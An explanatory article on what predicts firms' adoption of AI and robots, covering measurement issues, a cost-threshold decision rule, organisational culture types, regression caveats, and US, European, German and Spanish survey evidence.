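# What predicts whether firms adopt AI and robots, and whether organisational culture is one of the predictors

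## What adopting automation means, what organisational culture is, and how a survey links them

Automation is the use of equipment or software, here mainly robots and artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that workers would otherwise do. Two plants in the same industry, with similar products and customers, can differ in whether they use welding robots at all. Economists and management researchers try to explain such differences by asking firms which technologies they use, then comparing the answers with other facts about the firms, such as the number of employees, the education of the workforce and how they are managed. Some researchers also include organisational culture, meaning the values and norms that people in an organisation share and that shape how they decide and behave.

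### AI, robots, firms and establishments

The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. The member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, added "content" in a 2023 revision, and the word covers generative AI, which produces new text, images or software code on request. The OECD concedes that no clear line separates AI from other software. For example, most people once counted optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text, as AI. Most no longer do, although it uses textbook AI methods. An office manager who has used it to read invoices for fifteen years could honestly answer yes or no when asked whether the office uses AI.

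The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. Industrial robots are a narrower category. The 2021 standard, which IFR's *Industrial robots* reproduces, requires an automatically controlled manipulator that users can reprogram for different purposes and that moves along at least three axes. A machine that can only cap bottles is therefore not an industrial robot, and neither is a script that copies figures between spreadsheets, even if its vendor sells it as a "software robot".

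Survey designers use looser wording because the people answering are busy. According to the Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023), the 2019 US business survey described robots as reprogrammable, multipurpose machines that perform complex sets of actions automatically. It described AI as making machines intelligent, so that they can perceive, analyse and respond appropriately to their surroundings.

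Measured adoption also depends on whether a survey counts firms or establishments. The Census Bureau's *Glossary* defines an establishment as a single physical location where business takes place, and a firm as one or more establishments under common ownership or control. A bakery with one shop is both. If a company has ten plants and uses robots in only one, a survey of firms records one adopter, while a survey of establishments records one adopter and nine non-adopters. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* uses "firm" more narrowly, for only the establishments that a company has in one area and industry, and calls the whole company an "enterprise".

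### Adoption, intensity of use and the replacement of workers

Adoption means that a firm reports using a technology in its work, however little. Testing it or planning to buy it does not count. The wording of the question matters a good deal. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows this with the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of American businesses. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it broadened the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it uses AI.

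Intensity of use means how many workers use the technology, in how many parts of the business, and for how many hours. A yes-or-no question about adoption doesn't measure this. Allen points out that a large firm is more likely to answer yes simply because it has more people and operations, even where the technology has a smaller effect on its business. Suppose that every worker has a 2 percent chance of using AI in a way that the person filling in the form would count. A firm of 10 workers then has an 18 percent chance of being an adopter, and a firm of 200 has a 98 percent chance. Firm size strongly predicts adoption in this example, even though the expected share of workers using AI is the same in both firms.

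Published adoption rates also depend on whether statisticians count every firm once or weight firms by number of employees. In Allen's American figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and 56.2 percent of employment. If those firms adopt more than others, the employment-weighted rate will be far above the share of firms that adopt, although both are correct.

Adoption does not imply that anyone loses a job. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, separately measures whether a firm uses AI, which business functions use it, which tasks workers use it for, and whether employment fell as a result. Workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, and firms sometimes adopt AI that none of their workers use in their own tasks. So a study showing that a trait predicts "AI adoption" does not show that it predicts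 heavy use, let alone layoffs.

### A simple decision rule

Why would one firm automate and a similar one not? A bare-bones answer treats the choice as arithmetic. The firm should adopt if

n × s > F + A

where n is the number of workers in the tasks that the technology affects, s is the yearly saving per worker, F is the yearly fixed cost of the technology, and A is the cost of reorganising work around it: retraining people, redesigning the line, losing output during the changeover. Reorganising is mostly a one-time expense, so A here is that expense spread over the years the equipment will last. The saving need not come from dismissals. The IFR lists better parts, less scrap, faster production and safer work among the reasons that companies buy robots, and a firm can put a money value on each of these and count it in s.

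Suppose a robot cell for packing costs $150,000 a year to own and maintain, reorganising costs $50,000 a year, and the firm saves $6,000 a year for each worker in packing (all numbers are invented). The right-hand side of the rule is then $200,000, so the cell pays only if packing employs at least 34 people. A plant with 40 packers would save $240,000 a year and should buy the cell, while a plant with 12 would save $72,000 and should not.

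The basic reason to expect size to matter is that both plants face the same fixed cost, and the larger one spreads it over more work. But n counts only workers in the affected tasks, so an insurer with 5,000 employees and no packing department has an n of zero for this machine. Where F is small, as with software rented monthly per user, the threshold drops and size should matter less.

Culture can affect this calculation in two ways. First, it can change A, the yearly cost of reorganising. If people in the 40-packer plant distrust every change from above, reorganising might cost $100,000 a year instead of $50,000. The total cost would then rise to $250,000, and the robot would no longer pay for itself. Second, culture can change the saving that managers *expect*, since nobody knows s in advance. If cautious managers in that plant guess $4,500 per worker, they expect to save $180,000 against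 a cost of $200,000 and turn the robot down, even though the true saving would have justified it.

Culture can affect the decision much less when a firm is far from the threshold. A plant with 200 packers would save $1.2 million a year, so reorganisation costs, A, would have to exceed $1 million to stop the purchase. At 12 packers, the robot is unprofitable however enthusiastic the firm is about innovation. On this reasoning, culture could well influence some firms and still be a weak predictor across all of them. The rule is crude because it leaves out the option of waiting for a cheaper model and the possibility that a firm can't borrow the money.

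### Sorting the possible predictors

Many things besides size could affect the four quantities in the rule. Researchers commonly sort them with the technology-organisation-environment framework, which Rocco DePietro, Edith Wiarda and Mitchell Fleischer set out in 1990. TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework*, an entry in an online catalogue of theories, lists what each part covers. The technological context is the relevant equipment and processes, both inside the firm and on the market. The organisational context is the firm's size, how centralised and rule-bound it is, its staff, its spare resources and the links between its employees. The environmental context includes competitors, the state of the economy and regulation. *Technology-Organization-Environment Meta-Review and Construct Analysis* (Thomas and Yao, 2023) reports that more than 80 published information-systems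 studies apply the framework. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (2025), a review of AI in non-profit organisations, calls it the gold standard but notes that many see it as generic and broad. The criticism seems fair, because the framework doesn't predict whether a centralised firm, for example, will adopt more robots or fewer. It is most useful as a checklist of what else a researcher should measure.

The TheorizeIt list does not name culture. *Organizational culture and the usage of Industry 4.0 technologies* (2024), by the University of Basel economists Wiese, Lehmann and Beckmann, places culture in the organisational context, but has to use a different framework to distinguish one culture from another.

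### The competing values framework

Helfrich, Li and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing an organizational culture instrument based on the Competing Values Framework*, define organisational culture as the basic values, assumptions and beliefs that an organisation's members share. They describe it as stable and subconscious, which makes it hard to measure with a questionnaire. Culture in this sense differs from a management practice such as reviewing production targets every month, which a manager can look up. Whether people feel safe reporting that they missed a target is closer to culture.

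The competing values framework came out of research in the early 1980s on what makes organisations effective. Cameron and Quinn recount in *The Competing Values Culture Assessment* that some organisations did well by being flexible and others by being stable and controlled. Some also did well through efficient internal processes, and others through their position with customers and against rivals. These contrasts became the framework's two axes, flexibility or control and internal or external focus, which together define four types of culture.

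| Type of culture | First axis | Second axis | What people in it prize | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Flexibility | External | Innovation, growth, risk-taking | Adhocracy, entrepreneurial, create |
| Group | Flexibility | Internal | Participation, trust, teamwork | Clan, team, collaborate |
| Rational | Control | External | Goals, productivity, competition | Market, compete |
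| Hierarchical | Control | Internal | Rules, stability, precision | Hierarchy, bureaucratic, control |

The four culture types have different names in different sources. *Organizational culture and sport*, a review of culture research, calls them clan, adhocracy, market and hierarchy. In the same order, Helfrich and colleagues call them team, entrepreneurial, rational and hierarchical, and Cameron and Quinn use the verbs collaborate, create, compete and control. Cameron and Quinn's "control" refers only to hierarchical culture, but the control end of the axis also includes rational culture. A sales office that ranks its staff by monthly revenue and a payroll office where nobody alters a form without a signature are both control-oriented, though they would feel very different to work in.

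The four types are ideal cases, and Helfrich and colleagues stress that real organisations should show all four to some degree. Researchers therefore score firms on each type, commonly in one of two ways. Cameron and Quinn ask respondents to divide 100 points among four descriptions of their organisation, one of which reads "The organization is a very controlled and structured place." A point given to control then can't go to innovation. Other researchers have respondents rate each description separately, say from one to five, so a firm can score high on everything. The meaning of "control-oriented firm" therefore depends on the method. It is a firm that leans towards control at the expense of something else if respondents divided points, but it may just be one whose manager gives high marks if they rated each description separately. This is one of several errors in measuring culture that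 can distort a comparison.

Cameron and Quinn call culture the largest single factor holding back organisational improvement and change. They say this in a workbook for a culture questionnaire from their own "product line", so it is better to treat the claim as a hypothesis.

### Two predictions about culture and automation

The four types lead to two different expectations about who automates.

One possibility is that innovation-minded firms adopt more new technology of every kind. People in a developmental culture look for new ideas and accept risk, so they should be quicker to see a gain in any new tool, from cloud storage to a robot arm, and less inclined to resist the disruption it brings. In the decision rule, their firms expect a higher s and face a lower A. Wiese and colleagues say any of the four cultures could encourage adoption, but they expect developmental culture to encourage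 it most because innovation is most central to it.

The other argument is that control-minded firms favour automation in particular. A robot repeats the same movement to the same tolerance all day, and a manager can measure its output exactly. People in hierarchical and rational cultures prize that consistency and measurability. Wiese and colleagues argue that firms with these cultures should therefore be more willing to buy AI and robots, while firms with developmental or group cultures would rather use technology to improve their products or customer service than to replace workers.

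Both predictions could be true if one looks only at the total number of technologies a firm uses. Innovation-minded firms might use more technologies overall, while control-minded firms might use fewer but lean towards automation. The predictions conflict over AI and robots specifically, and the Basel economists tested them on Swiss firms' use of those technologies.

The reasoning behind the control prediction is open to doubt. People in a hierarchical culture value stability, and installing robots disrupts a workplace before it makes anything more predictable, so the same culture might raise both the expected saving from robots and the cost of introducing them. The argument fits AI less well than robots, because a generative system can answer the same request differently on two occasions, which is unlikely to appeal to people who value precision, and a firm may use it to help its staff rather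 than replace them. Reasoning alone can't settle the effect of group culture either, since trust could make reorganising cheaper, but loyalty to colleagues could make managers reluctant to automate their jobs.

### How a regression tests a prediction

Suppose a researcher surveys 200 firms and finds that 25 percent of the control-minded ones use robots, against 10 percent of the flexible ones. That looks like support for the control prediction. Now split the same invented firms by size:

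| | Control-minded firms | Flexible firms |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 24 of 80 use robots (30%) | 6 of 20 use robots (30%) |
| Small firms | 1 of 20 uses robots (5%) | 4 of 80 use robots (5%) |
| All firms | 25 of 100 use robots (25%) | 10 of 100 use robots (10%) |

Among firms of the same size, culture makes no difference to whether they have robots. The gap appeared because large firms tend both to be control-minded and to have robots.

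A regression makes this kind of like-for-like comparison for many characteristics at once. In its simplest form the researcher fits an equation to the survey answers:

adoption = a + b × culture + c × size + d × industry + u

Adoption, the outcome, is 1 if the firm uses robots and 0 if it does not. Culture, the predictor of interest, could be 1 for a control-minded firm and 0 otherwise. Size and industry are control variables, which the researcher wants to hold constant. Industry would need several terms, one for each industry compared with a baseline. The letter a is a starting level, and u is everything about a firm that the equation leaves out. A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that fit the data best.

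If the coefficient b is 0.08, control-minded firms are 8 percentage points more likely to use robots than other firms of the same size and industry. When the outcome is instead the number of different technologies a firm uses, researchers often fit a Poisson regression, a model for counts, in which a coefficient of 0.08 means about 8 percent more technologies.

The standard error estimates how much b would vary from one sample of firms to another, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. With a standard error of 0.03, the interval around 0.08 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.14. Because this interval excludes zero, researchers would call the result statistically significant. With a standard error of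 0.05, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.18. That result is not significant, but culture could still matter, since a gap of 15 points would also be compatible with the data. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many firms. The interval accounts only for sampling variation, not for what the Census Bureau calls nonsampling error, such as a misread question or a wrong answer.

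Adding control variables can make an estimate worse. If an innovative culture attracts engineers, and engineers bring in robots, a researcher who holds the number of engineers constant removes the effect that culture has through them, and may conclude that culture has no effect on adoption.

Even a well-built regression predicts adoption only in the limited sense that knowing a firm's culture improves the guess about whether it has robots. That is enough for a robot salesperson deciding which firms to call. But a chief executive who is thinking of changing the culture to speed up automation needs to know that culture *causes* adoption, and the same coefficient could arise in other ways. Something unmeasured, such as an ambitious founder, might produce both the culture and the robots. The technology might have changed the culture (reverse causation). Or a single manager who fills in the whole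 form might describe the firm as innovative because they are proud of its new machines (common-source bias).

Cross-sectional data capture each firm only once, so they can't show whether the culture or the technology came first. Wiese and colleagues use data of this kind and describe their estimates as conditional correlations, not causal effects. They argue that reverse causation is unlikely because a culture takes many years to form and the technologies are recent. That is plausible for the culture itself, but the survey recorded a manager's description of it, given after the technology had arrived.

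Panel data follow the same firms over time. A researcher can then measure culture in one year and see which firms acquire robots over the next few, or compare a firm with its own past, which removes the effect of any fixed trait, such as its founder's character. The second method works poorly for culture, which changes so slowly that most firms offer little change to study. Panel data also don't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new chief executive may change the culture one year and order robots the next, even if the change in culture had no effect on the decision.

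## The US Annual Business Survey: how many firms automate and the reasons they give

The most detailed US figures on which firms automate come from the Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In 2019 the Bureau added questions on AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers in *Automation and the Workforce*.

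The Bureau sent these questions to more than 300,000 firms with paid employees, and 68.7 percent responded. It included every firm with over 500 employees and a sample of smaller ones. For each technology, firms reported whether they had not used it, had only tested it, or had made low, moderate or high use of it to produce goods or services between 2016 and 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues count low, moderate or high use as adoption. They exclude "don't know" answers and weight the rest to match the size, age and industry of all American employers. Dedicated equipment means machines that automatically carry out one fixed task, so a bottle-capping machine counts as dedicated equipment rather than robotics.

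None of these questions is about culture, but the survey is large enough to show how well size, age and industry predict adoption on their own. The Bureau also asked firms for their reasons.

### The share of firms and the share of workers

| Technology, 2016–2018 | Firms using it | Workers employed at those firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Robotics | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% |
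| Specialised software | 40.2% | 64.4% |
| Cloud computing | 34.0% | 61.8% |
| Any of the five | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The second column is higher because large firms adopt more often. The average robot-using firm had nearly eight times as many employees as the average American firm, and the average AI-using firm had about four times as many, as dividing the second column by the first shows. The worker figures count everyone employed at a firm that uses the technology, so a payroll clerk at a carmaker with robots counts towards the 15.7 percent. Only 15 to 18 percent of the firms with AI or robots reported high use.

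### Size, age and industry

Acemoglu and colleagues rank firms by size within narrowly defined industries, so that they compare a large bakery with other bakeries. Even among the largest 1 percent of firms in each industry, only 5.1 percent used robots and 5.5 percent used AI. Among firms just above the middle (the 50th to 75th percentiles), 1.7 percent used robots and 3.1 percent used AI. The decision rule in the previous section would predict this difference if fixed costs are high. They can be, since integrating an industrial robot into a production line can cost up to four times the price of the equipment.

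Younger firms were more likely to adopt AI and robots than older firms of the same size. Firms near the top of their industry's age range were 2.2 percentage points less likely to use AI than the youngest tenth, a large gap when the average is 3.2 percent. For robots the gap was about half a percentage point. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that young firms face fewer organisational barriers. In the decision rule, they would have a lower A because they have less to reorganise. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the barriers.

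Industry matters more than either. Robots were common only in manufacturing, where 8.7 percent of firms used them and 45.1 percent of workers were at firms that did. That share of workers was 75 percent in dairy products and 87 percent in hardware such as locks and hinges. Much of this variation is probably due to the kind of work each industry does, since robots weld and paint well but stitch shoes badly.

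Firms that paid higher wages in 2015 were also slightly more likely to be adopters. Firms with double the average wage of others were about 0.2 percentage points more likely to use AI. Higher wages may give a firm more reason to automate. Alternatively, skilled workers, who earn more, may make new technology easier to adopt, or the firm may have automated before 2015 and kept its better-paid jobs.

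Together, these traits explain little of the variation in adoption. R-squared, the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was 0.016 for AI and about 0.05 for robots, and most of that came from industry. Low values are normal for a rare yes-or-no outcome. A trait that raised a firm's chance of using AI from 3 to 10 percent would be a strong predictor, but the best guess for any firm with that trait would still be that it doesn't use AI. Culture could also matter, but the unexplained 98 percent of the variation in AI adoption is not evidence that it does.

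### The reasons firms gave

The Bureau gave adopters six possible reasons and let them tick as many as applied. Acemoglu and colleagues report the answers weighted by employment. Across the five technologies, 68 to 80 percent of users wanted to improve the quality or reliability of their processes, and 50 to 64 percent wanted to upgrade outdated ones. Fewer users, 20 to 36 percent, wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Meeting standards or gaining accreditation was the least common named reason.

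In the survey, 66 percent of robot users and 54 percent of AI users said that one reason they adopted the technology was to automate tasks that workers had performed, compared with 24 percent of cloud users. The robot figure gives bigger firms more weight. If every robot-using firm counts once, it falls to 40 percent, so bigger adopters must have given this reason much more often than smaller ones.

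The popularity of quality and reliability as reasons for adoption is little evidence that control-minded firms automate. People in hierarchical cultures prize consistency, but almost all managers want quality and reliability. In a 1991 survey of American manufacturers, plants also named quality improvement as a benefit more often than any other, ahead of lower labour costs. To learn about culture from the Annual Business Survey answers, a researcher would need to know whether control-minded adopters tick "automate tasks" more often than flexible ones in the same industry, and the Bureau did not collect the data for that comparison.

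### The obstacles they named

The Bureau also asked every firm, adopter or not, what had held it back.

| Answer | AI: non-users | AI: users | Robots: non-users | Robots: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing held the firm back | 41% | 52% | 41% | 64% |
| Not applicable to this business | 49% | 13% | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| Not mature | 2% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Lacked skilled people | 1% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
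| Lacked access to capital | 1% | 7% | 1% | 7% |

Roughly nine in ten non-users either saw no obstacle or thought the technology irrelevant to them. Users complained about cost more than twice as often as non-users, probably because firms learn what a technology costs when they try to use it, and many non-users have never checked the price.

Firms can answer "not applicable" for very different reasons. A dental practice has no use for a welding robot, so its n in the decision rule is zero. A law firm that gave the same answer about AI may not have looked into it, which is closer to a low expected saving and could well depend on culture. An answer that was correct in 2018 might also have been wrong by 2024, because the technology changed.

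The list had no entry for employee resistance, reluctant managers or the disruption of reorganising. Firms with those problems had to choose the nearest option or say that nothing held them back, so we can't judge the importance of culture from its absence in the answers.

More recent European evidence suggests a larger role for firms' internal capabilities. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, followed 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. AI adoption was lower where more firms reported what they call mismatch, meaning missing data or expertise, incompatible systems, or no perceived use for AI. This association strengthened over the period, while the associations with cost and with legal or ethical worries weakened. They acknowledge that the direction of causation is unclear, because firms that use more AI may also run into more skill shortages.

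### Whether stated reasons reveal real motives

A person filling in a form in 2019 might have been explaining a purchase that someone else had approved years earlier. "Improving quality" is also more comfortable to write than "replacing staff". Acemoglu and colleagues warn that some firms may be reluctant to disclose job cuts. Their warning is about a separate question on employment, where most users reported no change, but the same reluctance could reduce the number who admit to automating.

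The survey answers can be checked against records that the respondent didn't write. A firm that replaces workers with machines should spend less of its revenue on wages. Among firms of similar industry, size, age and location, and with the same use of the other four technologies, payroll as a share of revenue was 1.9 percentage points lower at those that used robots. That fits what they said about automating, although these firms may already have had smaller wage bills before they adopted robots.

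For AI the difference was zero, with a standard error of 0.4 points, even though 54 percent of users had given automation as a reason. The effects may not have appeared by 2018, or firms may have hoped for more automation than they got. AI is also hard to separate from the technologies that firms adopt with it, since 86 percent of AI users also used the cloud. The stated motive is a better guide to what robot users were doing than to what AI users were doing.

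According to the technology news site TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. The reasons firms give therefore probably reflect what they hoped for, or what they found acceptable to say.

### Founders and strategy before generative AI

The 2018 edition of the survey asked more about firms' owners. The Bureau sent it to 850,000 firms and asked about technology use in 2017. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) looked closely at about 75,000 start-ups (firms no more than five years old) whose owners had also answered questions about themselves and their plans. The results are dated, since they predate ChatGPT by five years, but few studies of this size record what owners want from a business.

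Among AI-using start-ups, 31.5 percent of the main owners had an advanced degree, compared with 22.4 percent across all the start-ups. Venture capitalists had funded 2.9 percent of the AI users and 0.9 percent of all the start-ups. Among AI users, 39.3 percent had recently introduced a process innovation, such as a new way of manufacturing or delivering goods, compared with 19.9 percent of all the start-ups. AI users were also more likely to rate intellectual property as very important (40.4 percent, compared with 18.1 percent of non-users). McElheran and colleagues call a strategy growth-oriented if the owner rated new products, new types of customer or new markets as very important. By that definition, 77.5 percent of AI users and 68.9 percent of non-users had a growth-oriented strategy.

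In a single regression with all these traits, process innovation was associated with a 5.4-percentage-point higher chance of using AI, and placing importance on intellectual property with a 6.1-point higher chance. Both differences are large relative to the average adoption rate of 6 percent. A growth-oriented strategy was still associated with AI use, but less strongly, and the associations with the owner's education and age faded.

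This mildly supports the idea that innovation-minded firms adopt more, because a growth-oriented strategy resembles what people in a developmental culture value. But the measure records one owner's priorities rather than the firm's culture, although the two may be similar in a firm of ten people. It also doesn't distinguish users from non-users very well, because more than two-thirds of non-users count as growth-oriented too. The process innovation result is partly circular, because adopting AI can itself be a process innovation. A start-up that installs machine vision to inspect its products, for example, could truthfully report both.

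### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The share of American firms using AI has risen several-fold since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses in its fortnightly survey used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper puts the rate at just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

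*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that 8 percent of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025, with Denmark highest at 42 percent. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) gives 13.5 percent for 2024, which means much of the increase came between 2024 and 2025.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, with rates of 78 percent in the United States, 71 in the United Kingdom, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. The British figure had been 61 percent in early 2025. Over 90 percent of executives said that AI had not changed employment at their firm in the past three years.

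Yotzov and colleagues also examined which British firms used AI. Productivity, number of employees, average pay and the age of the directors were the most reliable predictors when industry and the other traits were held constant. Without those controls, a firm whose directors were ten years older on average was about 5 percentage points less likely to use AI. This difference might reflect attitudes to new technology, but it could equally reflect the kind of business that older people run.

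### Why the adoption rates differ so much

| Source | Period | What counted as AI use | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues, US | 2017 | Any of five named technologies, in production | 5.8% | 18% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, US | 2016–2018 | AI, defined in general terms, in production | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, US | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% | 32% |
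| Eurostat, from Pulito and colleagues | 2025 | Any of several types of AI | 20% | n/a |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Any item on a list of AI technologies | n/a | 69% |

The top two rows come from successive editions of the same survey. The later edition has a lower figure, even though it covers three years, including 2017. Firms can't have used AI less over three years than in one of those years, so the change in wording is the most likely cause. In the 2018 edition, the Bureau named machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. The 2019 edition described AI as making machines intelligent. A doctor who uses dictation software would recognise it as "voice recognition", but perhaps not as AI under the 2019 description.

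The Bureau's change of wording in November 2025, from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, had a larger effect. Allen's growth figures imply a rate just under 10 percent in September 2025, and by November it was 17.3 percent, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. At the previous year's pace, two months of growth would have added less than one percentage point. The rate rose by 159 percent among manufacturers and by 47 percent among professional services firms, presumably because factory managers had taken "producing goods" to mean only the production line, while consultants had already counted AI used to write reports, since reports are their product.

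Sampling differences also make the European 20 percent and the American 18 percent less comparable than they look. Eurostat leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten people, whereas about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees.

Allen thinks that differences in which firms respond and how statisticians weight them probably account for a considerable share of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the executives' 78 percent in the United States. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rates were 60 to 70 percent, below the executives' average for the whole economy.

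Some of the remainder probably comes from the list that Yotzov and colleagues showed to executives, since people seeing a list remember things they would otherwise forget. It included text generation, visual content creation, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticking any one item made the firm an adopter. But only 9 percent ticked robotics, although firms with robots employed 15.7 percent of American workers in 2016–2018. This may be partly because the countries differ and Australia's answers are unweighted. Another possible reason is that the question was about "artificial intelligence technologies", and a manager with an ordinary welding robot may not think of it as AI.

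The respondents also differ. Around 10 or 11 percent of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey said they did not know whether their business used AI. A chief executive is more likely to know and, as Allen notes, may also feel pressure to report using it. Only about 10 percent of businesses answered the Bureau's detailed AI questions, so the result could be too high or too low if they differ from the businesses that didn't answer.

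This matters for a study of culture because differences in what managers count as adoption can distort comparisons between firms, even though a low overall rate does not. Suppose a manager in an innovation-minded firm counts a few employees' chatbot use as adoption, while a manager in a rule-bound firm answers yes only once there is an approved policy. The first firm would appear more likely to adopt AI even if the two used it equally.

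Finally, the technology has changed. Manufacturing and information led American adoption in 2017, at about 12 percent each, while finance, insurance and real estate together were below 6 percent. At the end of 2025, Allen put finance at 30 percent and professional services at 33 percent, while manufacturing was still only about 12 percent, even with the new wording. Text generation is now the most common use the executives report, and it requires no production line and little capital. Size has also become a less consistent predictor. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes a J-shaped pattern, in which the smallest firms depart from the usual rise in adoption with size. The factors that predicted machine vision in factories in 2017 may therefore be poor predictors of which firms pay for a chatbot today. The Danish surveys can be used to check this because they ask about generative AI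 separately.

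## Robots in German plants: size, labour and exports

A manufacturer with robots and 500 employees may have bought the robots because it was large, or grown large because robots let it undercut its rivals. German and Spanish data help separate the two explanations because they describe plants and firms before they had any robots.

### How the German survey asked about robots

Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) surveys nearly 16,000 establishments a year in its Establishment Panel. The 2019 questionnaire included a section on robots, and Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023) analysed the answers in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*.

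Interviewers asked whether each plant had used robots in the last five years. They described a robot as an automated machine with several axes or directions of movement, programmed to do specific tasks at least partly without human intervention. Service robots counted, but computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut and mill parts, did not. Respondents who said yes then estimated how many robots their plant had used in each year from 2014 to 2018.

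Telling respondents to leave out CNC machines greatly reduced the share of plants that reported robots. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) reports that about 15 percent of establishments said yes in 2017, when the same panel asked about robots and CNC machines in one question. In the 2019 sample, only 4 percent had robots.

That sample contains too many large plants, so Deng and colleagues weight it to match all German employers. They estimate that 1.6 percent of plants used robots in 2018. In manufacturing the share was 8.2 percent, close to the American figure of 8.7 percent. Even among makers of plastics and motor vehicles, only about a quarter of plants used robots. Robot-using plants employed about 30 percent of German manufacturing workers, while robot-using firms in the United States employed 45 percent of manufacturing workers there. Some of that gap arises because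 the American survey counts firms rather than plants.

Adoption is again a poor guide to how heavily firms use robots. The typical robot user in German manufacturing had two robots, while the top 2 percent of users had 141 on average.

### Predicting adoption from earlier traits

Deng and colleagues studied plants that had no robots in 2014, using their traits that year to predict which would adopt robots by 2018. They compared plants in the same industry and federal state. Over the four years, 184 plants adopted robots, and the average chance of adopting was about 2.5 percent.

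In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) similarly predicted robot adoption from each firm's traits in its first year in the survey. They used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, in which firms reported every four years whether their production process used "robotics". Of 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey, 644 adopted them later.

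The Spanish answers are noisy. Of the 644 adopters, 177 later stopped reporting robots and another 70 switched back and forth, whereas only two German plants gave up their robots. Some Spanish firms may have answered inconsistently. Such mistakes would not show up in the German survey, because each plant described all five years in one interview. The Spanish answers still contain real information, since investment in machinery rose in the years before a firm first reported robots, and Koch and colleagues found no such rise among similar firms that never reported any.

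*Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers*, by Leigh, Lee and Kraft, provides a smaller comparison from a single survey in late 2018. They invited 8,100 manufacturing establishments and got 428 usable replies, a response rate of 5.3 percent. Among the plants that replied, 27 percent used robots, three times the rate in the Annual Business Survey. The rate may be higher partly because Leigh and colleagues left out plants with fewer than ten employees, counted automated guided vehicles as robots and recruited some plants through public programmes that advise manufacturers. Plants with robots may also have been more likely to answer a survey about robots.

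| Trait | Germany: adoption, 2015–2018 | Spain: adoption, 1990–2016 | United States: use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation larger | +1.3 points | +7 points | Higher, but unclear after adding controls |
| Share of graduates 10 points higher | −0.3 points (−1.4 in manufacturing) | About −3 points | Not tested |
| Exporter | +3.0 points | +3 to 5 points | No clear difference |
| Higher average wage | No clear difference | No clear difference, or lower | Not tested |
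| Average chance | 2.5% | About 15% | 27% |

Together with industry and location, the traits of German plants explain about 7 percent of the variation in robot adoption, and 10 percent within manufacturing. That is slightly more than the American regressions in the previous section explain, but most of the differences in adoption between similar plants remain unexplained.

### Size

In both Germany and Spain, being one standard deviation larger raised the chance of adopting robots by about half of its average level. Both papers attribute this to the fixed cost in the decision rule. Among German manufacturers, a plant with 200 workers was about 5.5 percentage points more likely to adopt than one with 20. Outside manufacturing, size made little difference once the other traits were held constant.

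Koch and colleagues found that the quarter of firms with the highest output were the most likely to adopt robots. They also considered an argument for the opposite result, that large firms are more bureaucratic and so decide more slowly about new technology. Bureaucracy may still slow adoption, but in their data the advantages of size outweighed any delay it caused. To find the effect of bureaucracy, a researcher would have to measure it separately and compare firms of the same size.

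Size may also partly reflect production volume and the use of other technologies. In Leigh and colleagues' simplest model, doubling the workforce raised the odds of having robots by 31 percent. When they added production volume and six other technologies, the figure fell to 13 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Plants that made products in high volumes remained much more likely to have robots than plants with medium volumes. That fits the decision rule, since a robot recovers its cost by repeating a task, and even a plant with 300 workers may have few repeated tasks if it makes custom furniture.

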